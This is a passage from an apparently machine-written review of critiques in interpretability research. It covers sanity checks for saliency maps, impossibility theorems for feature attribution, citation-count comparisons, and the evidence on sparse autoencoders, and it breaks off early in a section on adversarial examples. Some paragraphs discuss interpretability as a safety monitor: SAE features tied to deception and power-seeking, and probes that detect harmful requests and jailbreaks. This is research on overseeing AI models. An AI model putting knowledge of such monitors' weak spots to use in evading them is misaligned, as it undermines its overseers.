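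The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one measures similarity. The bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the object's outline remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless, and a viewer could easily mistake the picture for a real explanation.

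The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no model. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The set of active units stays the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

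The critique was narrower than its reputation might suggest. Adebayo and colleagues hoped it would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". It was also partly an internal critique, since co-author Been Kim had helped invent SmoothGrad the year before.

### Replies to the tests

Some later work supported the critique. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that all the methods that, unlike Guided Backpropagation, leave the backward calculation unmodified responded to randomised weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) accepted the tests and repaired two older methods to pass them by comparing the gradients for all the labels instead of using only the gradient for the chosen label.

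Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights that digit. The map for an untrained network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. A match between the two maps is then no evidence against the method. Photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

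Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and it highlighted the correct photograph in each pair. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other, and may be so easy to pass that they can't separate good methods from bad.

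These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, because it responded to the model on at least one task. But it barely responded on ordinary tasks, so a user with ordinary photographs still cannot tell from the map whether the network learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the measurement. SSIM multiplies two fractions, and one of them is

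(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the fraction falls to about 0.005. A method that outputs random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good score may come from noise and not from sensitivity to the model.

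They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map will leave the patch blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer can leave even the output scores largely unchanged.

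This argument weakens as the randomisation reaches the lower layers, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even then. The point about noise still holds, and it undermines any ranking of methods by SSIM score.

Binder and colleagues also tested the maps in a different way, by covering parts of an image and measuring how well the maps predicted the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Some of the group had helped to invent LRP, which does poorly in tests that randomise the model's weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that tests that cover parts of an image have problems too, because their results depend on choices such as the size of the covered patches and what replaces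 them.

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the randomisation test in 2024. One version averages over many samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole model is random. The replies dispute whether the original tests measured a map's dependence on the model well enough to rank or reject particular methods, but none disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model.

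### Proofs about what the maps can show

A method can depend on the model and still mislead its users. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

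Models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated Gradients | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness makes the score 1 in every row, but a small increase in x raises the top model's output, barely changes the middle model's and lowers the bottom model's. A user cannot tell from the score which of these will happen, but the plain gradient shows it directly. A score of zero doesn't show the effect of a small increase either. The model x² − x has an output of 0 at both points, so its score is 0, but its slope at 1 is 1.

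The theorem extends this to many features and to any class of models rich enough to include typical neural networks. It applies when users want to know how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a loan applicant's credit score would help. If they use a complete and linear method, no rule for answering such questions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. This is a worst-case result, so a method could still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested these methods on eight standard datasets, where they often failed too.

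This makes it harder to say which of the cited methods passed. Under the theorem, the plain gradient does well for questions about very small changes, while Integrated Gradients, which many consider more reliable because of its mathematical properties, does badly. Bilodeau and colleagues list several applications of such methods, including clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis. In one clinical trial study, researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this does not follow in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

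Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers sets of models that fit the data equally well but rely on different features. If one model relies more on feature A and another relies more on feature B, a faithful ranking must order the two features differently for each model, so it can stay the same across models only by leaving the pair unranked. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The result applies to rankings meant to hold across equally good models, so it does not rule out an accurate map for one fixed network.

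### Citations to the critique and to each method

Ecosyste.ms' *awesome_deep_learning_interpretability* reproduces a list of about 160 papers with their citation counts, which the list's owner last updated in November 2023. The list does not identify the database used, but the counts are all in one table and probably share a source. An older copy, titled *深度学习可解释性的相关论文* ("Papers on the interpretability of deep learning"), is undated, but its contents suggest it is from 2020.

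Subtracting the older counts from the newer ones gives the citations each paper gained over roughly three years. All the papers were in print throughout, so this removes the methods' head start over the critique. The critique gained 1,104 citations, rising from 249 to 1,353.

| Method | Result in the critique | Count, about 2020 | Count, 2023 | Gain | Gain ÷ critique's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
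| Grad-CAM | pass | 2,444 | 13,006 | 10,562 | 9.6 |
| Gradient | pass | 2,745 | 6,142 | 3,397 | 3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | mixed | 755 | 3,654 | 2,899 | 2.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | fail | 2,268 | 4,645 | 2,377 | 2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | pass | 356 | 1,479 | 1,123 | 1.0 |

The citation ratio has no clear relation to the test results. The methods with the highest and lowest ratios both passed, and the one that failed, Guided Backpropagation, falls between them. If authors were citing methods despite the critique, Guided Backpropagation should have the highest ratio, but its ratio of 2.2 is one of the lowest.

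Even that figure overstates the citations to Guided Backpropagation, because the method has no paper of its own. It first appeared in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper on the design of image networks that many people cite for the design. Guided Grad-CAM, the other method that failed, comes from the same paper as Grad-CAM, which passed, so a citation count can't separate the work that used one from the work that used the other.

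Given these gains, at most about 10% of the works that newly cited Grad-CAM could also have cited the critique. Leaving it out was probably not a fault in most of them, since Grad-CAM passed the critique's tests. For the paper that introduced Guided Backpropagation, the maximum is about 46%, so more than half of the works newly citing it left out the critique, though an unknown share of them had no interest in saliency maps.

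Failing the tests did not visibly slow citation growth either. The count for the Guided Backpropagation paper doubled between the two lists, and the count for the gradient paper, about a year older, rose by a factor of 2.2. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two papers and one of them is cited largely for other reasons.

The critique by Adebayo and colleagues is one of the most cited papers in the field. It ranks 25th on the 2023 list, above most of the methods there. Paper Digest, a service that ranks conference papers by influence, placed it tenth among papers from NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine learning conference, in its March 2026 edition. The same service placed the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues fourth for ICML 2017.

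Adebayo and colleagues' paper was cited unusually often for a critique of saliency maps. Two others from the same period, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* and *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, had 597 and 515 citations on the 2023 list. Both showed that small manipulations can change a map in unintended ways. Adebayo and colleagues also offered a test that researchers could run on their own methods, which gave them a reason to cite the paper even if they had no interest in the dispute.

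More recent counts can't be reliably compared. In May 2026, one website listed 2,324 citations for the critique by Adebayo and colleagues, and another listed 7,396 for Sundararajan and colleagues, both without identifying the database used. An OpenAlex record from April 2026 lists 20,561 citations for Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues. Rankless' profile page *Been Kim* also uses OpenAlex data but lists only 206 for the critique, because it counts only citing papers that have themselves been cited. Dividing 20,561 by 206 would give a ratio of about 100, ten times the figure from the 2023 list, but nearly all of that difference would come from the counting rules.

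### Specialist and applied papers

The hand check for this case covers six papers from 2025 and 2026. They came from searches about saliency maps and the randomisation tests, so the sample over-represents authors who already know the critique. Most are by interpretability specialists, for whom these tests have become routine.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) handles the critique best. It randomises the last three layers of a network to test a new method, cites the reply by Binder and colleagues, and treats the result as one diagnostic among several. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), which studies Guided Backpropagation and similar methods, cites both Kokhlikyan's group and Yona and Greenfeld. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, lists the sanity checks among the standard ways to evaluate a map.

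*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also runs the test, but concludes too much from the result. The maps for its new image classifier changed when the model's weights were randomized, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes, and random noise would also pass.

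Specialists can also repeat the critique without mentioning the replies to it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats in its section on randomisation tests that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are independent of the model and its training data. That section does not mention that Yona and Greenfeld had found tasks where Guided Backpropagation does respond to the model. The replies have no usable citation counts, so it is unclear how common this omission is.

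The other two papers in the check are further from the core of the field. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* applies saliency maps to breast MRI and cites the critique as evidence that looking at a map is not enough to judge it. But its subject is how to evaluate explanations, so it is not a typical medical paper. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) uses saliency maps to interpret small networks that distinguish a handwritten 4 from a 9. The map for a correctly classified 4 highlights its vertical stem and crossbar, which the paper takes as confirmation that the network has learned meaningful features. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies, since the map for an untrained network might highlight the same strokes. The check covered how this paper uses the maps but not its reference list, so the paper does not count as a case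 of omission.

Researchers further from the field may well be less aware of the critique, but this evidence is not enough to establish that. The check did not sample ordinary applied papers, such as medical studies that use a saliency map to support a diagnosis, so it cannot compare applied authors with specialists. Grad-CAM's high ratio would fit this pattern if most of its citations came from applied work, but the counts do not identify the citing authors. Journal data on critical letters allow a more direct test because researchers can use them to measure how far a citing paper's topic is from the original paper's.

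A useful sample of applied papers would have to be selected by method as well as field. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images that used Guided Backpropagation. Leaving out their critique would matter most in recent medical papers that rely on that method or on Guided Grad-CAM. In papers that use Integrated Gradients, omitting the work of Bilodeau and colleagues would matter more than omitting that critique, particularly where doctors or patients might act on what the scores seem to show.

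## Sparse autoencoders and the critiques of their usefulness

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for finding the concepts that a model represents internally. They became popular among interpretability researchers after two papers in autumn 2023. By early 2025, critics had reported that simpler methods beat SAEs at several practical tasks. Some of the main work on both sides appeared only on websites, which makes this dispute unusually hard to measure with citation counts.

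SAEs address the problem that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

### How an SAE works

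An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, c, most of which are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from c. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used these formulas:

- encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …
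- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Each row of the matrix M is the direction f of one feature. The encoder measures how far x points in each direction, adds a learned offset b and sets negative results to zero, which gives the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, a copy of x. The loss is the sum of a reconstruction term, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, and a sparsity term, which penalises feature strength at a rate of α and so encourages the SAE to use few features. Many later SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the K largest strengths, a design called TopK.

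A toy example has only two activations and three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "French" with direction (0, 1), and "French text about dogs" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A French sentence about a dog produces the activations (3, 4). If α is 0.1, four possible descriptions of this sentence have the following losses:

| Feature strengths | Copy | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Total loss |
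|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 3, French 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| French text about dogs 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| French text about dogs 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| none | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The top two rows both copy the activations perfectly, but the combined feature has the lower loss because the loss penalizes one strength of 5 less than strengths of 3 and 4 together. To produce the combined feature, the encoder would first measure how far x points in each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. It would then add offsets of −3, −4 and 0, which reduce the first two to zero. The loss does not measure how natural a description seems, though a person might find "dog" and "French" more natural. Several descriptions can fit the same activations, and the one with the lowest loss may not be the one the model uses.

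Real SAEs have tens of thousands of features or more, too many to label by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. The model then uses its description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

### What the original papers claimed

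Cunningham and colleagues tested SAEs on two small language models. On average, SAE features had higher interpretability scores than single neurons, random directions or directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers but minimal in the last one. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one layer, one for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activation.

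The paper also showed that features could influence a model's output. Given a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers swapped in feature strengths from a sentence with a different name and measured how closely the output matched the one for that sentence. For an equally close match, they needed to change fewer SAE features than directions from principal component analysis, which had also rivalled CCS.

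*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language, according to Anthropic, where the researchers worked. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic used that feature to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

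These papers claimed that the features were interpretable, but made much weaker claims about their usefulness for safety. Cunningham and colleagues mentioned safety as a motivation and hoped that their method would eventually make models more transparent. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying. A result that SAEs are poor detectors of harmful behaviour therefore contradicts a hope that many readers took from these papers, rather than the papers themselves.

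### SAEs against simpler methods

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported on the company's website that classifiers built from SAE features could slightly outperform ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this much more widely, on 113 yes-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

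The researchers imitated an engineer who picks whichever method does best on a validation set and then uses it on new data, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best would have given SAEs an unfair advantage. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Under normal conditions, the simulated engineer picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

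SAEs should have helped more on harder problems, since a probe built from a few meaningful features has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the data. The researchers therefore reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. They also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to its French translation.

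The comparison with Anthropic's earlier result shows how much depends on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word) beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole text, as in Anthropic's experiment, but the standard probes still used only the last token, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when both could use the whole text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

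In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

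The group also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes did significantly worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give SAE research lower priority, citing these results and parallel work by others. However, the sparse probes had quickly exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and the team still considered SAEs promising for investigating unexplained failures.

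Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the critiques are not fully independent. However, both researchers had little reason to want SAEs to fail, because Rajamanoharan had helped invent the type of SAE that Kantamneni's group tested, and the DeepMind team had released a large public collection of them.

In *AxBench*, a separate group (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes. They compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and other methods on 500 concepts. To steer with an SAE, they increased the strength of the relevant feature. A language model then judged whether each response was fluent, followed the user's request and included the concept. On a combined scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, while SAEs scored 0.165.

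SAEs also did worse at detecting the concepts. A detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. SAEs scored 0.695, while a method that merely subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it scored 0.942. Wu and colleagues cautioned that the SAE feature labels may have been inaccurate, in which case some of the low scores would come from choosing the wrong feature.

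### Random models, random seeds and frozen weights

Other critiques concern whether SAE features show what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped.

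An SAE can score well even on a random network, because the network still passes on information about the words in its input, and a feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe. Most features in the random models responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety, which may mean they were more abstract. So the SAEs had found something different in the trained models, but the standard scores did not reflect it. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar comparison on their one-layer model, and there the scores did differ between the trained and random versions. Heap and colleagues also found a gap for small models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

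If an SAE recovers the true list of a model's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with the most similar available feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were close enough. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a small model and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

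One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, so the unshared features were not all noise. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other. The overlap depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between smaller SAEs that used a sparsity penalty like the one in the formulas above, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable than TopK. They concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

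*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, although some designs recover many more than others.

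Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real language models and trained SAEs with part of each SAE fixed at or kept close to its random starting values. If the standard tests measure how well an SAE has learned, these restricted SAEs should have scored far lower.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
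| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The table shows that good scores on these four tests aren't enough to establish that an SAE found meaningful features. It doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because none of the restricted SAEs was completely random. When the decoder was fixed, the encoder could still learn, and in one version the decoder's directions could move up to about 37 degrees from where they started.

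### Replies from SAE researchers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model towards a topic. Many methods work well for known concepts, and an SAE is at a disadvantage because its copy of the activations contains less information than the original. But unlike a probe for a known concept, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody thought of, because it produces its features before anyone has decided what to look for.

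They give two examples of success. In one, researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers. In the other, Anthropic researchers traced the concepts that a language model uses when it writes a poem or adds numbers. Members of their own team conducted the headline study, so it is not independent evidence for their position.

This reply explains the probing and steering results well. It also fits the safety problem that first made SAEs attractive, because developers may not know in advance what is wrong with a model. Paulo and Belrose's results matter less for this use if researchers can check each discovery separately. A concept that predicts readership on new headlines is a real finding even if another SAE would have missed it. The problem is more serious for a safety audit, because the SAE used might miss a dangerous feature.

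Whether SAEs lead to more discoveries than simpler methods is still in doubt. In one of Kantamneni's datasets, the researchers used an SAE feature to find that many ungrammatical sentences were labelled "grammatical". In another, which labelled texts as written by a person or a chatbot, they used a feature to find that the chatbot's texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Nobody had been looking for either problem, so both were discoveries in Peng's sense. But the researchers later found both with ordinary probes too. SAEs may have been more convenient, particularly since public websites already describe their features.

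Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench's steering tests were unfair to SAEs. When they used labelled examples to select and label features, the steering scores rose almost to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. This result supports the caution about inaccurate labels and refutes any claim that SAE features are inherently bad at steering. However, their method needs labelled data, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they find concepts without it.

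The critiques leave largely intact the narrow claim of 2023, that many SAE features have meanings a person can describe and some have predictable effects on a model's output. The claim that these features are the model's own basic units now has little support. SAEs look like a reasonable way to generate ideas about a model, but a poor first choice for monitoring it for a known danger.

Research on SAEs continued throughout 2026, much of it on these weaknesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the standard tests. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both SAEs and linear probes fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features. These papers show that academics are still interested in SAEs, but they don't show how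 much the large AI companies still rely on them.

### Comparing papers of different ages

Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 September 2023. AxBench and the critiques by Heap's group and by Paulo and Belrose appeared in January 2025, and Kantamneni's critique followed in February. In September 2026, the preprint was three years old and the January critiques were about 20 months old.

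In a hypothetical example, a claim and a critique of these ages each get 60 citations in their first year, 140 in their second and 200 in their third, spread evenly within each year.

| Measure in September 2026 | Claim | Critique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 400 | 153 | 2.6 |
| Average per year | 133 | 92 | 1.4 |
| First 12 months | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |

The total makes the claim look 2.6 times as popular as the critique, and only the comparison at equal age removes the error entirely.

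Even comparing citations from each paper's first 12 months can mislead in a young field. That period ended in September 2024 for the 2023 preprint and in January 2026 for the January 2025 critiques, and the number of papers that might cite them had probably grown in between. Kantamneni's group lists eight SAE designs released by the end of 2024, seven of which appeared after the middle of April that year. Suppose that researchers published 200 SAE papers in the earlier period and 800 in the later one. If a quarter of the earlier papers cited the claim and a quarter of the later ones cited the critique, the claim would get 50 citations and the critique 200, even though the same share of papers cited each.

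The comparison of saliency papers avoided this problem by counting citations over the same calendar years, but it compared papers at different ages. For SAEs, a better measure would be the share of SAE papers from one recent period, such as the first half of 2026, that cite each work. That would hold the size of the field constant, and every paper counted could have cited both the claims and the critiques. This measure would also come close to the co-citation rate.

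Criticism of SAEs is also spread over many papers, which makes citation counts harder to compare. Korznikov and colleagues cite ten critical works in a single sentence. Suppose 100 papers cited the same original paper and each also cited one of those ten critiques. The original would have 100 citations and the average critique 10, a ratio of 10, even though every paper had cited a critique. A fair comparison would therefore count the papers that cite at least one critique relevant to their use of SAEs.

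This section gives no citation ratio because it lacks dated counts from a single database for the papers involved. Such counts may exist, but for these papers they would need unusually careful checking.

### Web articles, changed titles and changed authors

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its website on 4 October 2023, and the paper appears to have no preprint. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on the same site on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues posted a preprint of it only in May 2026, and they still ask readers to cite the 2024 web article. A database that dates the work from the preprint would start its "first 12 months" when the work was already two years old. It might assign citations from those two years to a separate entry or to none.

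The 2023 preprint of the third original paper lists Hoagy Cunningham as first author, but the conference version is by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Kantamneni's group cites "Cunningham et al., 2023", while Korznikov's cites "Huben et al., 2024". Searching for only one name will therefore miss many citations.

Smith and colleagues published their critique only on the web because they did not consider their results "a good fit for turning into a paper". Both Peng's and Korznikov's groups cite the post, so it has reached the formal literature even if databases do not count it. The critique by Heap and colleagues was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and Kantamneni's group cites it under that title. Paulo and Belrose cite another critique, then under review at a conference, as the work of "Anonymous".

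Reference lists can also contain mistakes that inflate a citation count. Kantamneni and colleagues list Anthropic's web article on SAE classifiers twice, as 2024a and 2024b, with the same web address, so a program that counts references could record two citations instead of one.

These errors probably do not cancel out. Two of the three original papers began as web articles, compared with one of the five main critiques from early 2025. The other four critiques had preprints from the start, and Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both published theirs at ICML 2025. A database that handles web pages badly would therefore tend to undercount citations to the claims more than citations to the critiques, making the citation ratio too low. In the CCS case, the ratio would probably be too high, because the original claim was in an ordinary paper and some of the early criticism was in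 forum posts.

### SAE papers from 2026

This case was only partly checked by hand, and most of its papers came from searches for criticism of SAEs. Six papers from 2026 cite at least one of the critiques. Three of them, by Korznikov's group, Peng's group, and Jørgensen and Hansen, discuss the negative results at length. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites both Kantamneni's group and Paulo and Belrose, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* cites Kantamneni's group. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* cites *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Paulo and Belrose's critique, and Peng's reply.

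Nearly all of these papers are about how well SAEs work, so they could hardly have omitted the critiques. Like the saliency papers, they show that specialists know the objections, but not how often people who simply use SAEs mention them.

Two other papers are closer to ordinary use. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites all three of the original works. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs as a scalable way to break activations down into "sparse, interpretable latent features". The check did not establish whether either paper also cites a critique, so neither is counted as omitting one.

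Which critique papers like these should cite depends on how they use SAEs. An author who relies on interpretability scores should mention the results on random models, and one who treats the features as a model's true components should mention Paulo and Belrose. The probing results matter most to an author who proposes SAEs for detecting a known danger, and much less to one who uses them to explore which concepts a model contains.

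## Adversarial examples, where critiques fared very differently

Criticism of sparse autoencoders is recent and spread across many papers. Research on adversarial examples is older, and critiques of it have fared both much worse and much better. One reportedly has 2% as many citations as the paper it challenges, while another has nearly three times as many as its target.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice, yet the model may call a dog a plane. Researchers usually limit the size of the change, commonly to 8/255, meaning that no colour value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than 8. A defence is a way of building or training a model to withstand such changes. The model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies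 correctly while someone is trying to fool it.

### The claim that adversarial examples are features

Earlier researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as flaws in the model, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that models learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Small changes to an image can reverse these patterns.

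In their formal version, each image x has a label y of +1 or −1, and a feature f turns the image into a number.

- A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after the worst permitted change to every image.

Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.8 for the shape of an animal's ears and 0.2 for a faint texture in its fur. If permitted changes can lower the average by at most 0.1 for ear shape and 0.5 for texture, the worst-case averages are 0.7 and −0.3. Both features are useful, but only ear shape is robust, because the changes can make the texture point to the wrong answer on average.

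The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model would put it in a particular wrong category, then labeled it with that category. A new model trained only on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. To a person, every training label looked wrong, so a model that learned from the visible content would have done worse than guessing. The new model must have learned from the alterations, which therefore held information that also applies to unaltered pictures.

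Accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, when the researchers chose the wrong categories at random, but this result is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that faint traces of visible features could explain at least 23.5 of the effect's 88 percentage points in the version he analysed. The original team replied that they had designed the experiment with fixed wrong categories to rule this out.

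### The reply that some are just bugs

Three months after the preprint, the online journal Distill published a set of comments on it. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced alterations that fooled one model but had almost no effect on other models trained for the same task. He then used these alterations to repeat the mislabelling experiment.

| Alterations | Fooled the original model | Fooled a newly trained model | Accuracy after training on mislabelled pictures |
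|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

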